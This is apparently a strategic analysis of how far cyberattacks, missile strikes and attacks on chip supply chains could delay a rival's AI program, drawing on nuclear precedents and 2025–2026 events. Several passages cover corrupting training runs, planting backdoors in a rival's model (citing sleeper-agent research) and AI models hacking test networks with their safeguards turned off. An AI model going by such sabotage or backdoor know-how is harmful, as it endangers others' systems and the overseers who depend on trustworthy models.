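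These findings fit together if the raid increased both the work Iraq had left and the effort it put in. The time to a weapon is roughly the remaining work divided by the effort per year. If an attack doubles the work but leads the rival to triple its effort, that time falls by a third. If the rival was barely trying before, as Iraq apparently was, even a very destructive attack can lead it to get a weapon sooner.

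Syria reacted differently when Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, in September 2007. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later judged that the building was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the site and did not retaliate. Israel did not acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which helped the Syrian government avoid a public humiliation that it might have had to avenge. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, argues that the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without ending them. But nobody has shown that Syria rebuilt the reactor, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war. Its program was unusually easy to stop because it had relied on North Korean help and a single hidden building.

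### Iran since 2025

Iran had a much larger program, with several sites and thousands of trained people, and it had already recovered from the Stuxnet cyberattack. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its main nuclear facilities. President Trump said the strikes had "totally obliterated" three main sites, while a preliminary report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested a setback of only months (Michigan Public, 2025). The Pentagon later estimated the setback at one to two years.

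The bombing severely damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) lists damage to the three main enrichment facilities, the centrifuge factory and the plants that prepare uranium for enrichment. Iranian officials said the country had stopped enriching. But about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran also stopped letting inspectors into the bombed sites, so the attackers lost their best source of information about the program.

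In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that inspectors could see regular activity at Iran's bombed nuclear sites on satellite images but could not tell what it was. The United States and Israel began a new air campaign the next day. Three months later, the IAEA's assessment of Iran's nuclear program had hardly changed, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). In August, experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might still have enough material, if processed further, for up to ten bombs.

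In late October 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that there was no evidence of Iran repairing the sites hit in 2025 and 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). The known facilities have therefore been out of use for about 16 months, longer than the most pessimistic early estimate, though keeping them out of use took a second, much longer campaign. However, The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the exact location of an underground enrichment site at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material.

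It is too early to say whether Iran will turn out more like Iraq or Syria. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, published before these strikes, warned that bombing can halt a program temporarily while driving it underground and giving the attacker a false sense of security. The first two effects fit Iran fairly well, but the attackers do not seem to have felt secure, since they struck again within nine months.

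### When states attack

These cases are famous and may not be typical. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) provides a dataset of every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. Attacks are rare. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) counts more than a dozen since 1941, including several in the same wars. Iran and Israel both bombed Osirak, for example, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr during the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s.

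Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the decision to attack a nuclear program depended on how threatened the attacker felt by the country seeking the bomb, and that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did little to deter attacks. A history of violent conflict between the two countries was one of the strongest predictors of an attack (estimated coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006). Other researchers later reproduced that coefficient from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the finding on new cases.

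The dataset covers only attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, so it can't support the conclusion that fear of retaliation would also fail to stop an attack on Chinese data centers. It also shows only when states attack, not how much delay they gain.

### Two attacks that Washington decided against

The United States has twice considered attacking the nuclear program of a large power that was about to catch up, but did not attack either time.

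From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The US government instead proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. Preventive war still had advocates in 1950, when the secretary of the navy publicly suggested that Americans might have to become "aggressors for peace". The Truman administration disowned the idea, and the Air Force suspended a general who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

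The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had the bomb, partly because of moral objections and partly because of military weakness. The American arsenal was small for most of those years, and in 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. Poor intelligence also made it hard to judge how long an attack could safely wait. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month, almost four years before that date.

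China's nuclear program looked like an easier target. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the American debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary operations, and American officials discussed preventive action with visitors from Taiwan (National Security Archive, 2001). The head of the US arms control agency mentioned an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities, perhaps arranged with Moscow, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in July 1963, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

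The argument against attacking came largely from a State Department study of October 1963. The study argued that a Chinese bomb would serve mainly to deter an attack on China, and that American forces would remain so much stronger that China would still have to avoid a major war. It advised that "present policies require no change". The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that the study immediately influenced the secretary of state, Dean Rusk. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

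China's first nuclear test also showed that American analysts had misjudged how China would build a bomb. They had expected a plutonium bomb and had paid most attention to a suspected reactor at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which they had believed was not yet producing any. Bombing Baotou would have provoked China without stopping the test.

Neither decision has led to the disaster that the advocates of attack feared, at least in the sixty years since China's test. This may have been luck, since the Cold War included several close calls. But in both cases the leading country lost its monopoly and coexisted with its rival, and the officials who recommended coexistence in 1963 predicted China's behaviour better than those who wanted to bomb it.

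### How far the comparison with AI holds

Advanced chips resemble heavy water in that few factories can make them, and Taiwan's place in the supply chain is similar to Vemork's. But the Germans never had the several tons of heavy water they needed to run even one reactor, whereas a trailing AI program already has working chips in many buildings. Cutting off new supplies would leave those chips running, and attacking them directly would mean hitting a large number of buildings.

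Knowledge is harder to destroy than equipment. Bombing wrecked Iran's centrifuges but left its specialists' expertise, and probably its enriched uranium, intact. Model weights, like the uranium, could survive the destruction of the equipment that produced them, and they are even easier to save because a laboratory can keep many copies.

Civilian use complicates attacks on both nuclear facilities and data centers. Vemork was mainly a fertilizer works, and the bombing killed people who had nothing to do with heavy water. Iraq maintained that the Osirak reactor was for science. Large data centers also serve businesses, hospitals and governments, so much of the harm from destroying one would fall outside the AI program. The IAEA has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, because of the risk of a radiological accident. That argument doesn't apply to data centers, since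 they contain no radioactive material.

An attack on China's AI program would also target a country with nuclear weapons, which Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran did not have when their enemies bombed them. The closest precedents for attacking a program the size of China's are the two attacks that the United States decided against.

A short delay may help an attacker more against an AI program than it did against the German bomb program. Six months made little difference to Germany, which was many years from a bomb, but could matter a great deal when the whole AI lead is only a few months, especially when progress is very fast. The attacker would get the full six months only if the rival had nowhere else to do the work. Germany had no second source of heavy water, but a large AI company can often move a training run to another data center.

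## How far could cyberattacks disable or delay a rival's AI program?

A cyberattack is the cheapest way to attack an AI program, and the least likely to start a war. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney puts cyberattacks at the mild end of possible attacks on a rival's AI, below hired saboteurs, assassinations and missiles. He notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, unlike missile strikes on another country's data centers. Hackers may also be able to reach many buildings without attacking each one separately. But it is uncertain how much delay they could cause.

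### Interruptions and hidden damage

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, hackers or insiders could corrupt a model's weights or training data, disrupt the software that manages a training run, or attack a data center's cooling or power.

Interrupting a training run delays the victim fairly little, because large runs often break down and developers are set up to recover. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because the software regularly saved a copy of the partly trained model and restarted from the latest one. If a saboteur doubled the failures in such a run, and the share of time lost rose from 10% to 20%, a run that would have taken 100 days would take about 112.

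An attack on cooling or power can stop a whole site, but the operators notice at once and start repairs. The lasting harm depends on what breaks. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* covers a 2021 blackout at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The nuclear analyst David Albright explained that power is easy to restore, but that centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, can shake themselves apart if they stop abruptly. Computer chips usually survive a power cut, so a data center would mostly lose time to repairs. These might take days, or many months if the attack ruined large electrical equipment that is slow to replace. A rival short of chips would find it harder to move the work elsewhere in the meantime.

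Hidden corruption could cause a much longer delay, because the victim loses all the work done since the damage began. If attackers corrupt a run on day 20 and the engineers find out on day 80, they have to go back to a copy saved before day 20 and repeat 60 days of training. They also lose the time it takes to find the cause. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that such attacks are hard to detect because the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. But laboratories test their models throughout training, so severe damage is likely to reveal the attack, and damage too slight to notice may not delay the rival much.

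The victim may also stop trusting its own models. Delaney suggests that an attacker could plant hidden malicious behaviour in a rival's model, or claim to have done so, and that the rival might then be afraid to use it for sensitive military work. The rival would find it hard to prove that the model had no hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained hidden behaviour into models and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove it. The victim could retrain from an older copy if it knew which copies had not been tampered with.

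Ordinary security practice limits all of these attacks. Offline backups protect code and weights from deletion. If a training network is kept off the internet, attackers need an insider or equipment that someone carries in. Attackers also usually can't reuse the same flaw, because a victim that finds out how they got in will close that route at all its sites.

The attacker may never learn whether the sabotage worked. If the rival's next model is late or disappointing, the cause could be the sabotage, an ordinary bug or a bad research idea, and the rival may not release the model at all. A leader that needs to know how many months it has gained might attack again to be sure, or turn to missiles, whose effects are visible in satellite images.

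### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, is the best-documented case of cyber sabotage against a strategic program. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. The worm interfered with the centrifuges' speed and hid the problem from the operators. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm had to arrive on a portable drive, perhaps carried in by an unwitting employee. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimate that the worm could have taken months to reach the plant.

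Using data from international inspectors, Albright and colleagues found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of at most 8,692 installed. Up to 10% of these fragile machines could fail in a normal year, so the extra losses roughly equaled a year of ordinary breakage. Iran also disconnected about 1,800 machines in the worst-affected part of the plant. Yet the plant's production of enriched uranium rose significantly over the same three months and stayed higher afterwards. Albright and colleagues thought production was still well below what the machines should have achieved, so the worm may have slowed its growth.

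Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused differ widely. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, and that other experts were sceptical. A follow-up analysis by Albright's institute, quoted in the Iran Times, found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of enriched uranium. According to Datamation, Ivanka Barzashka argued in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that Stuxnet had been "of net benefit to Iran" because it exposed weaknesses in the plant that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

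Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Iran could lose centrifuges and still add to its stock of uranium, just as a laboratory could lose some chips and still finish its next model on time. But the losses also used up scarce materials. Albright's institute thought Iran might be able to build only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total. Iran had 9,000 installed and had already lost about 1,000 others to routine breakage, so losing another 1,000 left it with enough materials for 1,000 to 4,000 more. For the same reason, China would find it harder to recover from an attack that permanently damaged chips than from one that interrupted their use.

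The worm did some of its damage by staying hidden. Iran's engineers could not explain why the centrifuges were failing while their instruments showed nothing wrong, and managers shut down parts of the plant and dismissed scientists. The secrecy ended in the summer of 2010. By then the worm had spread well beyond Natanz, apparently because of a programming error, and a security company in Belarus had identified it. Outside experts then explained publicly how it worked. Even so, in an analysis published that December, Albright and colleagues could not rule out bad manufacturing as the cause of the broken centrifuges. The attackers probably had better information, but they too had to judge events inside a closed plant.

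The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet showed how complicated this kind of cyberattack is to build, which makes offence harder and defence more feasible than people assume. He disputed the common view that it had begun an era in which weak states could easily cripple strong ones. He thought cyberattacks slightly increase strong states' power over weaker ones and appeal most when deterrence is working. A state deterred from bombing its rival may still be willing to hack it, which describes the United States and China fairly well, although China's defenders are far more capable than Iran's were in 2009.

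Rebecca Slayton reached a similar conclusion in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), which compares the costs and benefits of Stuxnet for each side. She found that the attack very likely cost more than Iran's defense. But she estimated that both governments valued the outcome so highly that cost probably mattered little to them. A leader that believes its whole lead is at stake might also care little about cost.

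### What an AI lead adds

When Lindsay and Slayton were writing, every stage of a cyberattack needed scarce experts. AI can now do much of that work. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends.

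The institute also tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended one. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December both OpenAI models had broken into a much better-protected network in every completed run, though the testers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time, so even a modest lead in AI could give a state a hacking ability that its rival lacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at five hours and 18 minutes, with an estimated computing cost of $50.

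The network had no security staff defending it, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The lack of defenders matters more than the disabled safeguards, because a major laboratory would be watching for intruders, while a government might persuade or compel its own companies to switch the safeguards off. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

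AI is also finding flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and lets a computer check that a user or a software update is genuine. In July 2026 Anthropic described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a standard cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. A more serious finding followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

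A government that kept such a discovery secret might be able to enter a rival's systems through a weakness the rival did not know it had to fix. The US government instead urged a faster move to the new standards. These are public, so China can adopt them or its own equivalents. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others will follow, and the companies warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

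### How long the advantage would last

A leader can use a newly found flaw until the rival fixes it. If the rival's models find the flaw six months after the leader does, the repair takes one month, and the leader needs two months to prepare an attack, the leader has about five months to use it. Better AI shortens both the preparation and the repair, and the rival may receive a fix from someone else long before its own models find the flaw.

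The first of those periods is probably shrinking. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best models on hacking tasks by six to ten months in 2025, and by less in early 2026. It cautions that this may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. Companies can slow the spread by restricting access, as OpenAI did when it judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI at first limited the strongest functions to trusted testers.

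Repairs are speeding up as well. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the core of Linux, the operating system that runs most large data centers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Chinese data centers also run Linux, so an American program to find and fix flaws in widely used software would protect China's AI companies along with American ones. The United States could keep some flaws secret for use in sabotage, but American hospitals and laboratories would then stay exposed to anyone else who found them. That is a serious risk for a country that depends so heavily on software. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*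 (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI currently favours attackers because defenders can't use it as freely. An automatic repair that crashes a hospital's computers is a disaster, whereas a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. For months software makers issued fixes at record rates without a matching rise in attacks. But by late November the NCSC was seeing a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap open models against familiar weaknesses. These incidents are mostly evidence of what happens to organisations that neglect basic security. A leading Chinese laboratory would probably be a harder target, because it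 has skilled staff, capable models of its own and a government that already worries about American AI.

Delaney counts an attack on a rival's AI program as successful only if it delays the rival by at least six months. He gives China about a 60% chance of doing this to the United States if China feared losing its place as a great power, but that estimate covers every method up to nuclear strikes. It would be hard to cause a six-month delay with cyberattacks alone. An interruption that the victim notices might delay it by days or weeks, and corruption that stays hidden through most of a long training run might set it back two or three months. To cause a longer delay, the hackers would have to break in again after the victim had been alerted, or destroy equipment that takes many months to replace.

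## How long would strikes on data centers and chip plants delay a rival?

Missiles and drones can destroy chips that a cyberattack would usually only take offline temporarily. The delay may still be short, because a growing AI program receives so many new chips that it soon replaces the ones it lost. To delay a rival for years, an attacker also has to stop the deliveries by attacking the plants that make the chips.

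### How fast new chips replace destroyed ones

Suppose a country's stock of AI compute doubles every T months, and an attack destroys a fraction f of it while new chips keep arriving on the old schedule. If the stock was 1 before the attack, 1 − f is left. Over the next t months the country receives 2^(t/T) − 1, exactly what it would have received in peacetime. The stock returns to its old level after

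t = T × log2(1 + f)

If a rival's stock of chips doubles every nine months and strikes destroy 90% of it, the rival would need about 8.3 months to return to its earlier stock. Even destroying every chip would delay it by only nine months, because a stock that doubles in nine months adds as much in that time as it held at the start.

When the country returns to its old level of compute, it is still 8.3 months behind schedule, because it would have had 1.9 times as much by then without the attack. The delay shrinks to about 3.3 months a year and a half after the attack and to less than a month after three years. The country still permanently loses some research time. A project that would have needed all of its compute for the next 12 months would take about 17 months.

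This arithmetic assumes that the attacker strikes once, that growth would have continued at the same pace, and that buyers can still pay for new chips, still want them, and have somewhere with electricity to put them. A country whose stock doubles only every 18 months needs nearly 17 months to replace a 90% loss. China is short of chips, so it would probably recover more slowly than the United States.

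The most important assumption is that chip deliveries continue as planned, which would no longer hold if chip plants were destroyed. If only a share s of the planned chips arrives, the rival gets back to its old level after T × log2(1 + f/s).

| Share of planned chips that still arrives | Months to replace a 50% loss | Months to replace a 90% loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Half | 9.0 | 13.4 |
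| A tenth | 23.3 | 29.9 |

The stock of chips doubles every nine months. Cutting deliveries to a tenth adds more to the delay than raising the share of chips destroyed from 50% to 90%.

### A model of strikes on compute

A compute-denial model published in 2026 replaces this simple arithmetic with forecasts for the United States and China. It starts from the amount of "effective compute" needed to train a given AI, such as a superintelligence or an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Effective compute includes better algorithms as well as more chips, so halving the computing an algorithm needs for the same performance has the same effect as doubling the hardware.

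The model then projects how much compute each country will have and how it will be spread among sites, using a published forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on large clusters. In the model, China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the attack, as the United States blocks some imports, smuggling and rentals. Another model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how quickly algorithms improve as compute grows. Finally, the author removes the chips that an attack would destroy and measures how much later each country reaches the target.

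The author groups the attacks by severity.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the target date |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain | Very little delay from hitting data centers; nearly ten times as much, at its peak, from hitting the supply chain early |
| Medium | Data centers and the supply chain together | A peak delay not much longer, but later strikes stay effective |
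| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of the new compute that comes online each month | Much longer delays |

In the minimal scenario, destroying 50% to 90% of existing compute hardly changes the date, as the replacement formula implies. The supply chain is a better target because few plants make the most advanced chips or package them with memory. Destroying those plants would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years, even if their suppliers of machines and memory were unharmed.

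In the maximal scenario, the attacker prevents most chips from being made and destroys most of the rest soon after installation. If a tenth of planned chips leave the plants and a tenth of those survive, the rival keeps 1% of its planned deliveries. According to the replacement formula, the rival would then need almost five years to make up a 90% loss. That assumes planned production would have kept doubling, which is doubtful over so long a period.

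The author advises thinking of attacks on compute as delaying a rival by roughly one to five years. In no scenario did an attack in the last year before superintelligence cause a delay of more than three years. These estimates depend on uncertain forecasts, especially of how fast AI will improve its own algorithms. They are still more useful than the general claim that data centers are easy to destroy, because they show that a determined rival would eventually succeed.

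Even the shorter delays would require a large attack. The author conservatively counts several dozen targets, some of which would need several hits because a single site can contain many halls and separate power connections. This partly explains why a RAND essay on the same question refers to hundreds of targets. Either number is far higher than in Israel's 1981 attack, which bombed a single reactor.

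### How pooling would reduce the delay

A government under attack could take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading AI company. In the compute-denial model, that company gets nine-tenths of the surviving chips and of all chips built later, stops serving customers, and uses them all for AI research and training. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike.

Before an attack, a country's chips are divided among competing companies, and each company uses much of its share to serve customers. Suppose the leading company has a quarter of national compute and uses 37% of it, the model's assumed share, for customers. That leaves about 16% of the national total for research. If an attack destroys 80% of the country's chips and the government pools nine-tenths of the rest for the company's research, the company has 18%, slightly more than before. It ends up with less only if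 the attack destroys more than about 82%.

A weak attack could therefore speed up the project it was meant to stop. In the author's example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan frightens Washington into concentrating American compute, which leaves the top laboratory with more than it would otherwise have had.

Pooling would be slower in practice than in the model, where it happens in the same month as the attack. Chips in distant buildings don't work together as well as chips in one cluster, and other companies would resist losing theirs. Hospitals and businesses that depended on the diverted computers would also suffer, though a government that has just been bombed might give little weight to that harm.

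China may have less to gain from pooling its compute after an attack because it may already have done so. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will centralise its compute in very large clusters so that at least one laboratory can nearly match the American ones. That would use up the reserve China could otherwise pool after an attack and put more of its best chips in a few places. The United States has a bigger reserve because its compute is spread across several large competing laboratories.

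### Early strikes, late evidence

Strikes on chip plants work best years before superintelligence, when most of the chips a rival will need have not been made. Once the rival has installed enough chips, destroying the plants has little effect, and the attacker has to strike many data centers instead. But an early attacker has the least evidence that the rival is close to anything dangerous, so it would have to start a war based on a forecast.

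The compute-denial model's author thinks a government would need to believe three things before it struck: that its rival was on the verge of superintelligence, that the rival would use it to dominate others, and that retaliation would be bearable. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the second belief could lead China to risk war. Strong evidence for any of these beliefs is likely to arrive late, perhaps through a spy's report or a startling new military capability. By then, destroying chip plants would do little, and strikes could delay the rival by three years at most.

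Three years would still be very valuable to a government that expected to lose everything. Even one extra year would more than double a leader's seven-month head start. But the author argues that a bombed rival would put its AI work under military control, move it to protected sites and concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker. A leader who wanted time for safety research would get it, but the rival would be less willing to be careful after the delay.

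China would find such an attack harder than the United States would. It would have to destroy many more targets, most of them across the Pacific, with a military less able to strike at that distance. It would also damage its own AI program, because Chinese companies rely heavily on Nvidia chips that come from the supply chain it would be attacking. If the United States responded with a similar attack, China would lose a larger part of what it needs to recover. The author considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible, though an American strike on a nuclear power would also be enormously difficult.

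### Would the rival really keep going?

All of these estimates depend on how much a program can achieve with fewer chips. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers the rule of thumb that ten times as much compute gives a lead of about one to two years. Destroying 90% of a rival's chips cuts its compute tenfold, so it should set the rival back by roughly that long if the loss is permanent, and by less if it is temporary. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months despite a large disadvantage in compute, which also suggests that the delay would be limited.

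A strike on a trailing rival's chips would probably delay it less than a strike of the same size would delay the leader, because the rival can still copy the leader. This makes strikes less useful to a leader trying to delay its rivals.

Better algorithms can make up for lost chips, but finding them takes experiments, and experiments need chips. A program that permanently loses 90% of its compute needs algorithms ten times as efficient to get back to where it was. If efficiency doubles every six months, that takes about 20 months. If the shortage of chips halves the rate of discovery, it takes about 40. The compute-denial model includes this effect of chip losses on research, but nobody has observed a leading laboratory after such a loss. The surviving chips would go to the most promising experiments, so research might slow by much less than 90%.

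The model also assumes that construction continues as planned, but private investors and insurers might avoid buildings that a foreign air force has threatened to destroy. The author accepts that an attack would discourage private investment and treats the results as applying to a government that pays whatever is needed to stay on schedule. If nobody replaced the missing investment and deliveries fell by half, recovery from a 90% loss would take about 13 months instead of eight.

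A large state could probably afford to rebuild. Thirty sites like Huawei's at Horinger, at $6.4 billion each, would cost $192 billion, less than the $220 billion that Amazon alone has committed to capital spending in 2026. The United States could buy replacement chips with that money as long as the plants in Taiwan survived. China would find it much harder to get chips for new data centers than to pay for the buildings.

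### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Iran's attacks provided the first real evidence on how data centers recover from military strikes. On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began their second air campaign, drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. This was possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centers in a war.

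The drones could stop the computers without hitting them. AWS described structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). The sites went offline. Kahn (2026) reports outages in banking and payments, and ride-sharing and food delivery apps also failed.

AWS had planned for the loss of a single location. It divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centers that back one another up if one has a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the standard backup plans failed. In Bahrain, the damage eventually covered several zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that this damage exceeded what AWS had designed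 its services to survive.

Recovery has been very slow. In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was replacing the equipment and promised an update "in the coming months" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that Amazon gave no date for recovery and that the UAE was considering underground data centers.

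Most customers recovered much faster than the buildings did. AWS said most had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. Only customers with no copy elsewhere lost data permanently. An AI laboratory would very likely recover its model weights in the same way, from a backup or by copying them to another region.

These attacks show that a few drones can close a data center for at least half a year, longer than most of the cyberattacks discussed earlier would. They are much weaker evidence of how long an AI program would stop, because the sites were general-purpose cloud facilities and Amazon had many undamaged ones elsewhere. A strike on several dozen sites at once would leave far less spare capacity, especially when computing power is already scarce. Repairs may also have been slow partly because the war continued for months, making it dangerous to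 rebuild within range of Iran.

Amazon's investors do not seem to have panicked. A few weeks before the September announcement, the company unveiled a $6 billion data center campus in Louisiana, its third in the state. Because Louisiana is far from Iran, this is weak evidence of how investors would react to missile strikes on American data centers, but it does suggest that a company can lose sites in one region without cutting construction elsewhere. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival, and those abroad are often the easiest to reach.

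### What losing Taiwan's chip plants would do

The American program's most exposed supplier is the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all of the leading American AI chips, including Nvidia's. It makes most of them in Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast. A war over the island could destroy its plants even if neither side was thinking about AI. A blockade could stop exports without damaging the plants, and exports would resume once it ended.

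Rebuilding the plants would take years. TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, even with the company's Taiwanese engineers available to help. The most advanced plants also need lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, at a rate of a few dozen a year. TSMC's Arizona plants and those of Samsung and Intel would still produce some chips, but they could not quickly replace Taiwan's output.

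The United States would keep the chips it had already installed, so its lead in compute would stop growing but would not disappear. As a rough illustration, suppose the United States had 100 units of compute and China had 12. If the American total stayed the same and Chinese plants added 5 units a year, China would need nearly 18 years to catch up. If Chinese output started at 5 units a year and grew by half every year, catching up would take less than six years, though American production would probably have recovered by then.

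China would lose the Nvidia chips it now imports or smuggles, and the new ones its companies would have rented abroad. Its domestic supply depends mainly on SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips. If SMIC survived, China would have a small but steady supply while the United States had hardly any new chips. In that case, the loss of Taiwan would hurt the American program more in absolute terms and improve China's relative position. If American strikes destroyed SMIC as well, both countries would have to rely largely on the chips they already had, and the United States has far more.

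*Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants itself, so that China could not capture them. Destroying the plants to preserve an American AI lead instead would do the United States serious harm, because it would cut off the chips that widen its lead in compute.

An American government that wanted only to delay China would have more reason to attack SMIC's plants rather than Taiwan's. That would cut off China's main domestic source of advanced chips while Taiwan kept supplying American companies. But it would mean bombing the Chinese mainland and risking retaliation against Taiwan, and Chinese companies could still use smuggled chips and rent computers in other countries. The United States would have to close those routes too, which it can do without military strikes.

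## Would targeting researchers slow a rival's program?

A rival with enough money can replace wrecked chips and buildings, but experts take years to train, and the best ones know things they have never written down. For this reason, several governments have killed, kidnapped or threatened weapons scientists since the 1940s. There is no public evidence that a state has attacked an AI researcher, so what is known about the effects of targeting researchers comes almost entirely from nuclear and rocket programs.

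### The argument for the tactic

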